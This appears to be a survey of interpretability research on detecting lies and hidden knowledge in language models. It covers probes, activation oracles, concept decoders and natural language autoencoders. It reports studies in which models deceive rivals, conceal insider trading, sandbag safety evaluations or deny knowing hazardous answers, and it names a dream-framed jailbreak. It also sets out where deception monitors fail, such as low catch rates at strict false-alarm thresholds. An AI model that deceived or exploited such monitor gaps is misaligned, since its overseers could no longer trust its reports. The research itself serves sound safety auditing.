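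In the main experiment, the researchers trained a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and then applied it to the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. The probe therefore had to work on harder questions and in a setting where the model's answers were no longer reliable.

They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true example a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On Bob's hard questions, the floor was 0.53, from a probe that had learned Bob's answers. The ceiling was 0.87, from a probe with correct labels on Alice's hard questions. The best probe trained on easy questions, a logistic regression on "Yes" and "No" pairs, reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than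 the training questions.

These averages combine very different results across subjects. The same kind of probe recovered 88% of the gap on multiplication but only 40% on a set of science questions. Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer regardless of who was in the prompt, while probes in later layers sometimes tracked whatever the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as it could on its training questions, which requires no labels from Bob's prompts.

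CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on the easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, even though it needs no labels and can therefore use questions that nobody can label. One advantage of CCS was that it rarely learned to predict the model's output.

The quirky models are a favourable test in one respect, because each one still had to answer correctly for Alice and training therefore favoured keeping the correct answer available. A model rewarded for falsehoods in every context might not represent the truth as accessibly.

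### Truth and deception probes in 2025 and 2026

Prominent distractors remain a problem in newer models. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to tell correct solutions to maths problems from incorrect ones. Adding a note that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points. On statements by politicians and other public figures, nearly every method's predictions matched political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even though the prompt specified accuracy.

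In the same experiments, however, a probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger generalised to separating safe computer commands from malicious ones, with an AUROC of 0.87 on activations from the 70-billion-parameter Llama. On the 8-billion-parameter version, it scored 0.67. Canavan and colleagues worry that, without labels, users could not tell whether a probe had worked.

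How well a probe works also depends on the kind of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including logical truths, empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They did equally badly when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement went against the user's request. A probe trained on all these cases together did well on all of them, so a general direction for truth seems to exist, but finding it required labelled examples of the lies that the narrower probes had missed.

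Why would a probe that is nearly perfect on its training data fail so badly elsewhere? Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, offers an unusually clear explanation using a small game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. It should report the value truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on conversations with allies:

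| Secret value | Listener | Answer the game requires | Label for a truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ally | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Ally | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Rival | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the truth and the required answer are identical, so the labels cannot determine which one the probe learns. For a version of Google's Gemma trained by reinforcement learning to deceive every rival, the probe's AUROC on rival conversations was 0.006, meaning it ranked them almost perfectly in reverse. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the truth. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, and since the prompt states the secret value, it may only be detecting a copy of the input. Even so, the experiment shows that a probe's failure is poor evidence that a model has hidden what it represents.

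Probes for deception face the same ambiguity. They aim to detect when a model asserts something it represents as false, and their early results were very good. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained several of these probes on Llama 3.3 70B. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they tested the probes on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed in safety evaluations, and that logistic regression worked best. Jayabahu gives the probes' AUROCs as 0.96 to 0.999.

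*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that four open models produced themselves. In the benchmark's hardest part, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it has shown that it does know. The benchmark's standard probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.12 on this part. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without using activations, scored 0.916, because honest replies deny it much less often. A probe could therefore appear to detect these lies by recognising the wording of a denial.

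To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared lies and honest replies that used the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Their main directions for deception, derived from role-play, did no better on Llama than random directions might. They had more success with a direction for knowledge, which they found by putting the same denial after questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, then taking the difference between the two sets' average activations. This direction separated lies from honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third.

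A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many lies when its threshold is set to raise very few false alarms, as a monitor that reads every response requires. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified claims with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of deceptive cases with a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% with one that flagged 1%. It read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed transcripts from another, Gemini, so it must have relied on evidence in the transcripts rather than on Gemini's internal representations. On Liars' Bench, none of the six detectors that Al Zami and colleagues tested at a 1% false-alarm rate caught half of the lies. If 100 responses in 100,000 were lies, a detector that caught half of them at that rate would flag 50 lies and 999 honest responses.

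More varied training data help with some of these failures. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes which had failed when the style of the text changed scored about 0.98 on unfamiliar styles after training on a range of styles. But researchers can vary only the features they think of, and they need reliably labeled examples to check the result. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

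Reading a single concept from activations often takes little effort and sometimes works far beyond the training examples, but it is hard to know which concept the probe has learned. In another version of Jayabahu's game, two probes for the same Llama model both classified new ally conversations without error. On the same set of rival conversations, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080. A developer could not have known from the ally results which probe to trust.

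## Language models trained to answer questions about activations

Researchers must train a new probe, with new labelled examples, for each question they want to answer. Language models can already answer many kinds of questions about a text, so several research groups have tried giving them activations in place of words. A researcher could then type a question about the model that produced the activations, such as what secret word it is withholding or why it is about to abandon a line of reasoning.

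### Reading activations without extra training

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, converts an activation from a middle layer into token probabilities, as the model normally does only after its last layer. For "The capital of France is", the lens can show at which layer "Paris" becomes the most probable next token. But it only ranks single tokens, which is a poor way to express an idea like "the user seems to be a student".

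*SelfIE* (2024) and *Patchscopes* (2024) use a model's ordinary ability to write to describe activations in whole sentences. A researcher runs the model on one text and copies an activation, then runs it on a second text, such as a request to describe a certain word, and pastes the activation in at that word's position. The model continues the second text using the pasted activation in place of its own. *Patchscopes* treats this as a general scheme in which the researcher chooses a text, position, layer and model to copy from and another set to paste into. In this scheme, the logit lens is the special case of pasting into the last layer.

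These methods feed an activation from a middle layer into a model's early layers, which received only the embeddings of real tokens during training. The activation is therefore an unfamiliar kind of input, and the model's description may have little to do with it. Barez and colleagues present fine-tuning as the remedy.

### LatentQA

In *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt fine-tuned a language model, which they call a decoder, to answer questions about activations. They assigned the target model's properties themselves so that they would know the correct answers.

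A commercial language model first writes a "control prompt" that gives the target model some property, such as a personality or a topic to bring up, along with questions and answers about that property. The target model then processes a conversation that begins with the control prompt, and the researchers record its activations. They sometimes take activations only from the later part of the conversation, so that the decoder has to find traces of the control prompt where its words don't appear.

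In one training example that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce, a user asks the assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics in its next response. The assistant agrees, and the user then asks whether it has any thought-provoking idea to discuss. The question for the decoder is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer is that it presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

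The decoder begins as a copy of the target model. Its input is a row of placeholder tokens followed by the question, and the target model's activations replace the decoder's own at the placeholders. Training adjusts the decoder's weights to make the correct answer more probable and leaves the target model unchanged, though Pan and colleagues also used the trained decoder to alter the target model's behaviour. The trained decoder can take activations from a conversation that has no control prompt, but whether it still answers correctly depends on how well it generalises. Barez and colleagues list generalisation among the method's open technical problems.

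### Activation oracles

Researchers first trained such decoders on narrow tasks, such as answering questions about a model's instructions or its beliefs about a user, and tested them on similar questions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked whether more varied training would produce a decoder that can answer questions very different from those it was trained on. They call this kind of decoder an activation oracle.

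An oracle usually consists of the target model plus an adapter, a relatively small set of extra weights. Training adjusts only the adapter. The network produces activations as the target model when the adapter is off, and takes them as input as the oracle when it is on. The oracle's prompt gives the layer the activations come from, then one question mark as a placeholder for each activation, then the question.

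After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation to the list of numbers at its placeholder. If *h* is the oracle's own list, *v* is the target model's activation and |*h*| and |*v*| are their lengths, the new list is

*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

Suppose *h* is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and *v* is (0, 12, 16), which has length 20. Scaling *v* down to length 5 gives (0, 3, 4), so the oracle continues with (3, 7, 4). If *v* were ten times as long, the result would be the same, so the oracle receives an activation's direction but not its length. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that this keeps the input in the range the oracle was trained on. Rescaling also lets researchers feed in activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without recalibrating. Karvonen and colleagues add the activation to *h*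 because overwriting *h*, as LatentQA does, made activation lengths at this layer grow about 100,000-fold during training.

Their training set has about a million examples:

| Task | Examples | Typical question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting neighbouring words | 600,000 | Which tokens come after this? | The text itself |
| Classifying a text | 336,000 | Is this statement true? | Labels in seven existing data sets |
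| Describing an assistant's instructions | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | The LatentQA data |

In the largest part of the training mixture, the oracle receives activations from a text and has to predict nearby words, rather than answer the sort of question an auditor would ask. For "The capital of France is Paris", it might receive the activation at "France" and have to produce "The capital of". The words it must predict never overlap with the words whose activations it receives, so it has to use whatever information the activations carry about the surrounding text. Across hundreds of thousands of texts, that information will include subjects, languages, styles and speakers that no set of labels covers. Any text provides examples without labelling, and Anthropic compares the role of this task to the general training that language models get from predicting text.

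To test whether more varied training data helps when the amount stays the same, Karvonen and colleagues trained two oracles for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 400,000 examples each. One was trained only on classification and questions about instructions. The other had 60% of its examples on neighbouring words, and it did better on most tests despite having fewer than half as many examples of classification and questions about instructions. An oracle trained on the full million examples did better still.

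However, too much training on reproducing text can stop a reader from answering questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained readers for Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce the words before an activation, then fine-tuned them on the LatentQA questions. On one test, the readers first trained on two or three million passages attempted to reproduce the preceding words instead of answering the question.

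### Secret words and retrained models

The main tests used versions of the target model that other researchers had fine-tuned to have a secret. In the Taboo game, each of 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about its own word, such as "moon" or "cloud", but never says it. After the model declined a demand to reveal its word, the oracle received the activations and the question "What is the secret word in this text?" The word appeared nowhere in the conversation, and the oracle had trained only on activations from the original Gemma.

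The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations, which used the logit lens. This is an impressive gain given how many words the oracle could have chosen, but about four in five answers were still wrong, and an auditor wouldn't know which ones.

In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed an encoded instruction without disclosing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of reading activations. Both did worse than a method that needs no activations, in which the researchers started a user's message with words like "The secret is" and had the model finish it. In a third test, the model had learned to assume its users were a particular gender and to deny knowing it, and the oracle matched or beat every earlier method.

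Oracles are much easier to apply than those methods, some of which need several steps of tuning for each task, but the user still has to choose which question to ask and which activations to use. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each test and used separate prompts to pick the better one. They also found that in Taboo, the activation at the single token that opens the assistant's turn worked noticeably better than activations from the whole prompt, while the whole prompt worked better in the other tests. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't make these choices by scoring the oracle's answers.

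The test closest to an ordinary safety audit used six models retrained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Such training sometimes makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations too. The researchers gave each model and its original version the same harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and took the difference between their activations. The oracle had never trained on such differences, but when asked to describe "this text", it often gave a description related to the retraining. A second AI system, acting as the auditor, read ten of these descriptions and proposed what had changed.

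The auditor using the oracle averaged about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 2 means that the auditor identified the subject of the retraining. This matched the score of an earlier method designed for this purpose and was slightly higher than that of an auditor that could only talk to the models. Karvonen and colleagues argue that 2 was close to the highest possible score, because half of the retraining data was ordinary chat and only one of the six models behaved badly outside its own subject. But the models still gave bad advice within their subjects, and an auditor that identifies the subject and notices that something is wrong with it scores 3 or 4. The result therefore suggests that an oracle can help an auditor identify the right subject, but it is weaker evidence that an oracle can reveal that a model has become harmful.

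Karvonen and colleagues also adapted PersonaQA, a test from *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). They fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people with randomly assigned tastes and nationalities, then gave each model only the words "My name is" followed by a name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food, oracles for the open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, though the extra training tasks made no clear difference there. The scores may be low partly because the fine-tuned models don't represent the facts very firmly. Those models themselves answered over 80% of open questions correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

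Adding more kinds of training data helped fairly consistently. The full mixture gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. Training on descriptions of features from sparse autoencoders helped less, with small gains on classification and little or nothing on the audits. An oracle trained only on LatentQA's questions came close to the best earlier methods on the three secret-keeping tests, but it was much more sensitive to the training settings. On the gender test, it scored 91% with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best.

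### Forcing the answer through a list of concepts

An activation oracle does not explain how it reached its answer. Anthropic worries that an oracle may be capable enough to make inferences that the model it is reading has not made. Suppose a model's activations contain several clues that a user is Irish, but the model has not combined them. An oracle could combine them itself and wrongly report that the model has inferred the user is Irish. This is less of a risk with linear probes, which can do much less reasoning of their own.

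Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, limit what can reach the part of the reader that answers. Their reader has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 directions, or concepts, and scores each activation against all of them. It keeps the 16 highest scores, sets the rest to zero and turns the result back into a list of numbers for the decoder:

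encoded activation = *E* × Top16(*W* × activation + *b*)

Here *W* contains the concept directions, *b* is a list of constants, Top16 keeps the 16 highest scores, and *E* converts those scores into the decoder's input. In a version that keeps only two scores, an activation might score 4 for legal matters, 3 for explosives and 1 for cooking. The decoder would receive the first two but not the third. The decoder, a copy of the target model with an adapter, answers the question from these concepts alone. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

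Training has two stages, and the first needs no labels. The researchers divide a web text into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the first two pieces, the encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third. Without a correction, almost a third of the concepts stopped appearing in any token's top 16 during training, so the researchers added a term that pushes unused concepts towards the activations they most nearly match. This kept more than 90% in use. In the second stage, they freeze the encoder and fine-tune the decoder on questions about what the target model assumes about its user. A separate automatic procedure describes each concept in words, based on the texts where it is most active.

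Given enough text in the first stage, the reader performed as well as a version of LatentQA that receives the whole activation when both were asked about the two user attributes held back from training. Replacing the encoder with a standard sparse autoencoder gave poor results, so it matters that the encoder and decoder learn together.

The researchers then tested the reader on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful instructions. One asks for the instructions as part of a dream. The reader received activations from the prompt, before any response, and a question about what the assistant was thinking. It identified the harmful action 50% of the time, while every other method, including asking Llama itself, stayed below 30%. On a more complicated jailbreak, removing the limit of 16 concepts at test time more than tripled the reader's success rate, so the limit had evidently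 removed information that the decoder could use. Even with the limit removed, this decoder did better than LatentQA, which has the same structure and was trained on the same data. Training with a restricted input therefore seems to have made the decoder better at interpreting activations.

In another experiment, Llama had to name a large prime, such as the 9,950th, and the prompt contained the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever piece of mathematics. The reader without the limit was best at revealing the hint, with LatentQA a close second. The reader limited to 16 concepts had some success, but only after the longest training the researchers tried on this task.

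Some information is lost, but one can inspect the concepts behind a surprising answer. Llama usually says it refuses dangerous requests to keep users safe. When the researchers asked the decoder whether the assistant was "more concerned about the user or itself", it mentioned legal liability about half the time. For 48 of the 50 requests, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal or formal contexts. Huang and colleagues count this as independent support because the descriptions and the answers come from different procedures. This suggests that the decoder did not invent the legal theme, but the same description also mentions full stops and references to future events. A concept that broad may be active in many conversations unrelated to liability. The question also hinted at self-interest.

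A second example is more convincing. Llama often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When the reader was asked which non-numerical concepts were involved, it mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Meng and colleagues had already found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error. The answers that mention dates agree with this experiment, which changed the model's behaviour, and agreement with a list of concepts can't provide that kind of evidence.

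### Failures in use and attempted repairs

In early 2026, a small group of researchers tried the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models on safety tasks and found them hard to use. About half of the answers to questions about the target model's reasoning were vague or generic. In a logic puzzle, for example, an oracle might report that the model was considering different cases, which is hard to dispute but tells a researcher very little. When asked to predict the result of an arithmetic problem, the oracle kept producing "10" and "12", even when the true answer was 138 or −8,369.

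One of the group's tests used neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", which the target model had written both while solving a complete problem and while solving one that lacked a necessary number. The group gave the oracle the activations for each phrase and asked whether information was missing. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same answer for both problems. The group also suspected that some correct answers came from reconstructing nearby text, a skill directly trained by predicting neighbouring words.

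*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) attributes part of the problem to the LatentQA data. Its questions are often about details of a long prompt that the activations may no longer contain. The oracle is still trained to give the right answer, so it can be rewarded for guessing. The questions are also about instructions given to the model, while researchers mostly want to know about the model's reasoning.

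Their replacement starts from reasoning that the target model wrote. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cuts the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second half. The question should be hard to answer from the words of the first half but plausibly answerable from its activations. The second half provides the correct answer, but Sonnet can only estimate whether the first half's activations contained it.

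AObench, a collection of eleven tests, measures the effect of changes to the training method. Some tests come from earlier work, including Taboo, and others check whether an answer is specific, names the right subject, or changes when the same words come from a different context. On a scale where guessing scores 0, the original method scored 0.244. Replacing the LatentQA questions raised this to 0.310, the largest single improvement. The score rose to 0.435 with three further changes: taking the texts for word prediction from the target model's own output, using activations from five neighbouring layers, and doubling the strength of the injected activation.

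A combined score for avoiding errors such as invented details and wrong subjects rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues still call the gain in capability marginal, and say the main benefit is that the new oracles are less vague and follow instructions better. Oracles they trained on narrow tasks could match a linear probe but never clearly beat one. This favours the linear probe, which takes less compute, when a researcher has one question and enough labelled examples.

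*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes another method, which feeds activations from every layer of the target model into the matching layers of the oracle. Of the training, 37.5% covers what the target model assumes about its user, 37.5% covers neighbouring words, and 25% covers predicting the target model's own responses and the next step in its reasoning. Training on the target model's later behaviour reduces the need for invented instructions, because that behaviour provides the answers.

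Some apparent failures came from the scoring method. Oracles based on Qwen often answer "no" regardless of the question, so if half of the correct answers are "yes", they get about half right. But the probability they give to "yes" may still be higher when "yes" is correct, which AUROC captures and accuracy doesn't. On a test for sycophancy, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.83. They conclude that the poor results on sycophancy in the earlier trial were largely an artefact. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, since the earlier trial also measured AUROC and found 0.60, though with only 20 prompts and a larger model.

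The number of activations an oracle receives also affects how accurate its answers are. When asked to explain why a model was about to revise its reasoning, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness with only the final activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The relevant information may be spread across many positions.

Bauer and colleagues suggest guarding against invented answers by asking the same question ten times and accepting an answer only if at least eight agree. On Taboo, the oracle they tested was right 46.6% of the time without this filter. With it, the oracle gave an accepted answer in 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of those were correct. In 1,000 attempts, an auditor would get about 183 correct words and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 correct and 534 wrong. This is probably a good trade for an audit. The filter works less well against errors that the oracle makes consistently,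 like the repeated "10" and "12", and agreement is easier to define for a single word than for an explanation.

### The wording of the question

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes of wording moved their oracles' scores by about ten points in either direction. In one test, they asked about the same behaviour with "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" Huang and colleagues had the same problem with jailbreaks. They tried three phrasings and kept the best result for each method. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but it overstates what an auditor would get from a single attempt.

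Researchers can reduce some of these effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, then asks again with the options reversed and averages the results, because a language model may prefer whichever option comes last. Bauer and colleagues found that AUROC varied much less with phrasing than accuracy did. But calculating AUROC requires a set of cases with known answers, which an auditor with only one suspicious conversation doesn't have.

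A "no" from an oracle is particularly hard to interpret, because the target model may not represent the concept or the oracle may be unable to express it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between information that is present in an activation and information that an oracle can put into words. Anthropic adds that an oracle doesn't describe everything in an activation, so it won't mention something important that nobody has asked about.

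Positive replies have a different weakness, which is that the oracle may have invented them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, and it confidently gave an unrelated story about choosing a memorable brand name. They found such inventions harder to recognise than those of a natural language autoencoder, because the question gives the oracle a theme for a plausible answer. For example, if a researcher asks whether a model represents its user as Russian, "yes" may be a reasonable guess from the question alone. They caution that they trained their oracles on a single narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse. But even a well-trained oracle is given a question that reveals what the researcher suspects. If a tool that describes activations without being given a question also mentioned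 Russian, the researcher could at least rule out the question as the source of the idea.

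## Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then tries to restore the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one language model, the verbalizer, to describe an activation in a few short passages of text, and a second, the reconstructor, to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Unlike an activation oracle, an NLA trains without questions or known answers.

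Several people had the idea before or alongside Anthropic. Some of the winning entries for ARC's prize in 2022 scored a reporter by reconstruction. In 2023, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design, which they called a Consistency Lens. Slava Chalnev independently built a working version for Qwen3-8B. Chalnev's *Cycle consistent activation oracles* compares the principle to translation, where a sentence translated into another language and back should come out roughly the same.

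### From activation to text and back

The verbalizer starts as a complete copy of the target model. The researchers prompt it to describe a vector, and they replace the embedding of one special token in the prompt with the activation. The verbalizer then writes an explanation in four or five short passages. It never receives the text that the target model was processing.

The activations come from a single layer, which for the main Claude NLAs is about two-thirds of the way through the model. Before inserting an activation, the researchers rescale it to a fixed, large length. They suspect, though they have not studied it carefully, that a large input passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers whose weights can use it.

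The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that ends at the layer the activations come from. It reads the explanation inside another fixed prompt, and a learned formula converts its activation at the last token into the rebuilt activation. The conversion is necessary because a model that has read a description of a text is in a different state from one that is partway through the text.

### The reconstruction loss and FVE

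Let *h* be the original activation, *z* the explanation and *R*(*z*) the rebuilt activation. The error is the squared distance between the two lists, which one gets by subtracting them entry by entry, squaring the differences and adding them up. Training minimises the average error over many activations and explanations:

loss = average of |*h* − *R*(*z*)|²

The size of this number depends on how much the activations vary in the first place, so the researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

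FVE = 1 − loss / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the explanation and always returned *h̄* would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1.

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each of them to the average is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) for the first, the error is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08. If it returns (0.6, 0.8) for the second, the error is 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40. The loss is the average of the two errors, 0.24, so

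FVE = 1 − 0.24 / 0.5 = 0.52

Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the measure compares vectors and does not check whether any claim is true. A score of 52% therefore does not mean that 52% of the explanation is true.

### Two updates and a penalty

The two models learn from the same loss in different ways. The reconstructor learns by regression. It predicts the original activation from an explanation, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to reduce the error.

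The verbalizer cannot learn this way because its weights affect the error only through the text it writes. Gradient descent requires calculating how a slight change in the weights would change the error, but the verbalizer picks each word at random from a set of probabilities, and a word can't change slightly. The researchers therefore use reinforcement learning, with the negative of the error as the reward. For the open models, they use GRPO, an algorithm that samples several explanations of the same activation and compares their rewards. If four explanations lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.4, so training makes the first two more probable and the last two less probable.

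Both updates use the same batch of activations. Within each step, the verbalizer is rewarded as if the reconstructor were a fixed scorer. Over thousands of steps, however, the two models adapt to each other, and the loss does not require the text passed between them to be readable English.

A second term in the verbalizer's objective works against this. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If *p*₀ is the probability the verbalizer gave a word before reinforcement learning began and *p* the probability it gives now, then

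KL = sum over all words of *p* × ln(*p* / *p*₀)

If the verbalizer originally gave two possible next words a probability of 0.5 each and now gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. Training subtracts a multiple of this from the reward. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses a multiple of 0.01, so the penalty for this word would be about 0.004. The penalty discourages the verbalizer from changing how it initially wrote unless the change improves the copy. It only keeps the explanations similar to the earlier ones, so it can't make them true.

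### The warm start and its bias

Training is unstable if both models start as unmodified copies of the target model. The verbalizer has never received an activation from a deep layer in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. In some early runs, FVE rose even as the text degenerated into gibberish, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on a related task.

For this warm start, they cut off ordinary texts at random points and gave Claude Opus 4.5 the part before the cut. They asked it to list the most important features a language model would use to predict the next words, focusing on what the model "must be thinking about". The verbalizer then learned to produce Opus's list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. The warm start alone usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it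 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the Claude NLAs, and each doubling of training steps added roughly the same amount.

Opus had no access to the activations, so its lists are guesses based on the text, and the verbalizer starts out imitating them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They used mostly web text rather than conversations with an assistant because they expected Opus to have fewer preconceptions about a model that predicts text than about an assistant like itself.

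*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests the effect of the guesses by corrupting them. The experiments used Anthropic's training code on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In the first experiment, every guess ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and after the warm start the verbalizer reliably added that sentence to its explanations. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 iterations. This makes sense, because explanations were limited to 150 tokens and a sentence that never varies gives the reconstructor no information.

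In another experiment, Claude had to write guesses that were related to the text but false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The table compares an NLA trained on these false guesses with one trained on ordinary guesses. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the claims were true of the text.

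| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one made about eleven times as many true claims as the other. One reason may be that Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else. Explanations usually end with a passage about the last token, which seems to contribute most to the reconstruction. An NLA warm-started on these final passages alone reached an FVE of 0.67. False claims might also help if they vary with the text in a regular way. For example, a reconstructor could learn that "Portuguese fishing villages" in an explanation tends to go with a text about Latin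 American crafts.

Reinforcement learning thus removed words that were useless for reconstruction but left false ones that helped it or at least didn't hurt it. The experiments used a small model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's configuration, and even the ordinary NLA was much less accurate than the one for Claude Opus 4.6. The experiments still show that a high FVE doesn't rule out a bad warm start.

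### Steering with an edited explanation

Researchers can test an explanation by changing it and checking whether the target model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Earlier work had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 considers possible rhymes before it begins the second line. The NLA suggested that Opus does too, since its explanation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit and described the text as likely to end in a joke or rhyme about one.

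The explanation also contained obvious mistakes, including quotations that were nowhere in the prompt. To find out whether the part about the rabbit mattered, the researchers rewrote it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one rebuilt activation from the other:

Δ = *R*(edited explanation) − *R*(original explanation)

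The subtraction cancels whatever the two rebuilt activations have in common, including many of the reconstructor's errors, and leaves a direction from "rabbit" towards "mouse". The researchers then added this direction to the target model's real activation at the line break:

new *h* = *h* + α × |*h*| × Δ / |Δ|

The number α sets how strong the push is relative to the activation's length. Suppose the two rebuilt activations are (0.8, 0.6, 0) for the rabbit and (0.8, 0, 0.6) for the mouse. The shared first entry cancels, so Δ is (0, −0.6, 0.6). With α = 0.5, an activation of (0.6, 0.8, 0) becomes about (0.6, 0.45, 0.35).

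At strengths of 0.5 and above, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. The researchers put the success rate at only about half, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The plan may depend on several positions or on another layer, or the reconstructor may capture it imperfectly. Replacing the activation outright with the edited copy had no effect on Opus, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, where the researchers knew which layer held the plan and had trained an NLA for that layer.

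The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering might simply have made that word more probable. A second experiment avoids this problem. A prompt asked Opus for a random odd number, but a formula in the system prompt gave a reward for even ones, and Opus almost always answered with an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations of the activations at the end of the formula and steered with the difference. Opus then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than when steering in a random direction. The edit contained no number, so the steering must have changed something that affects the choice between odd and even.

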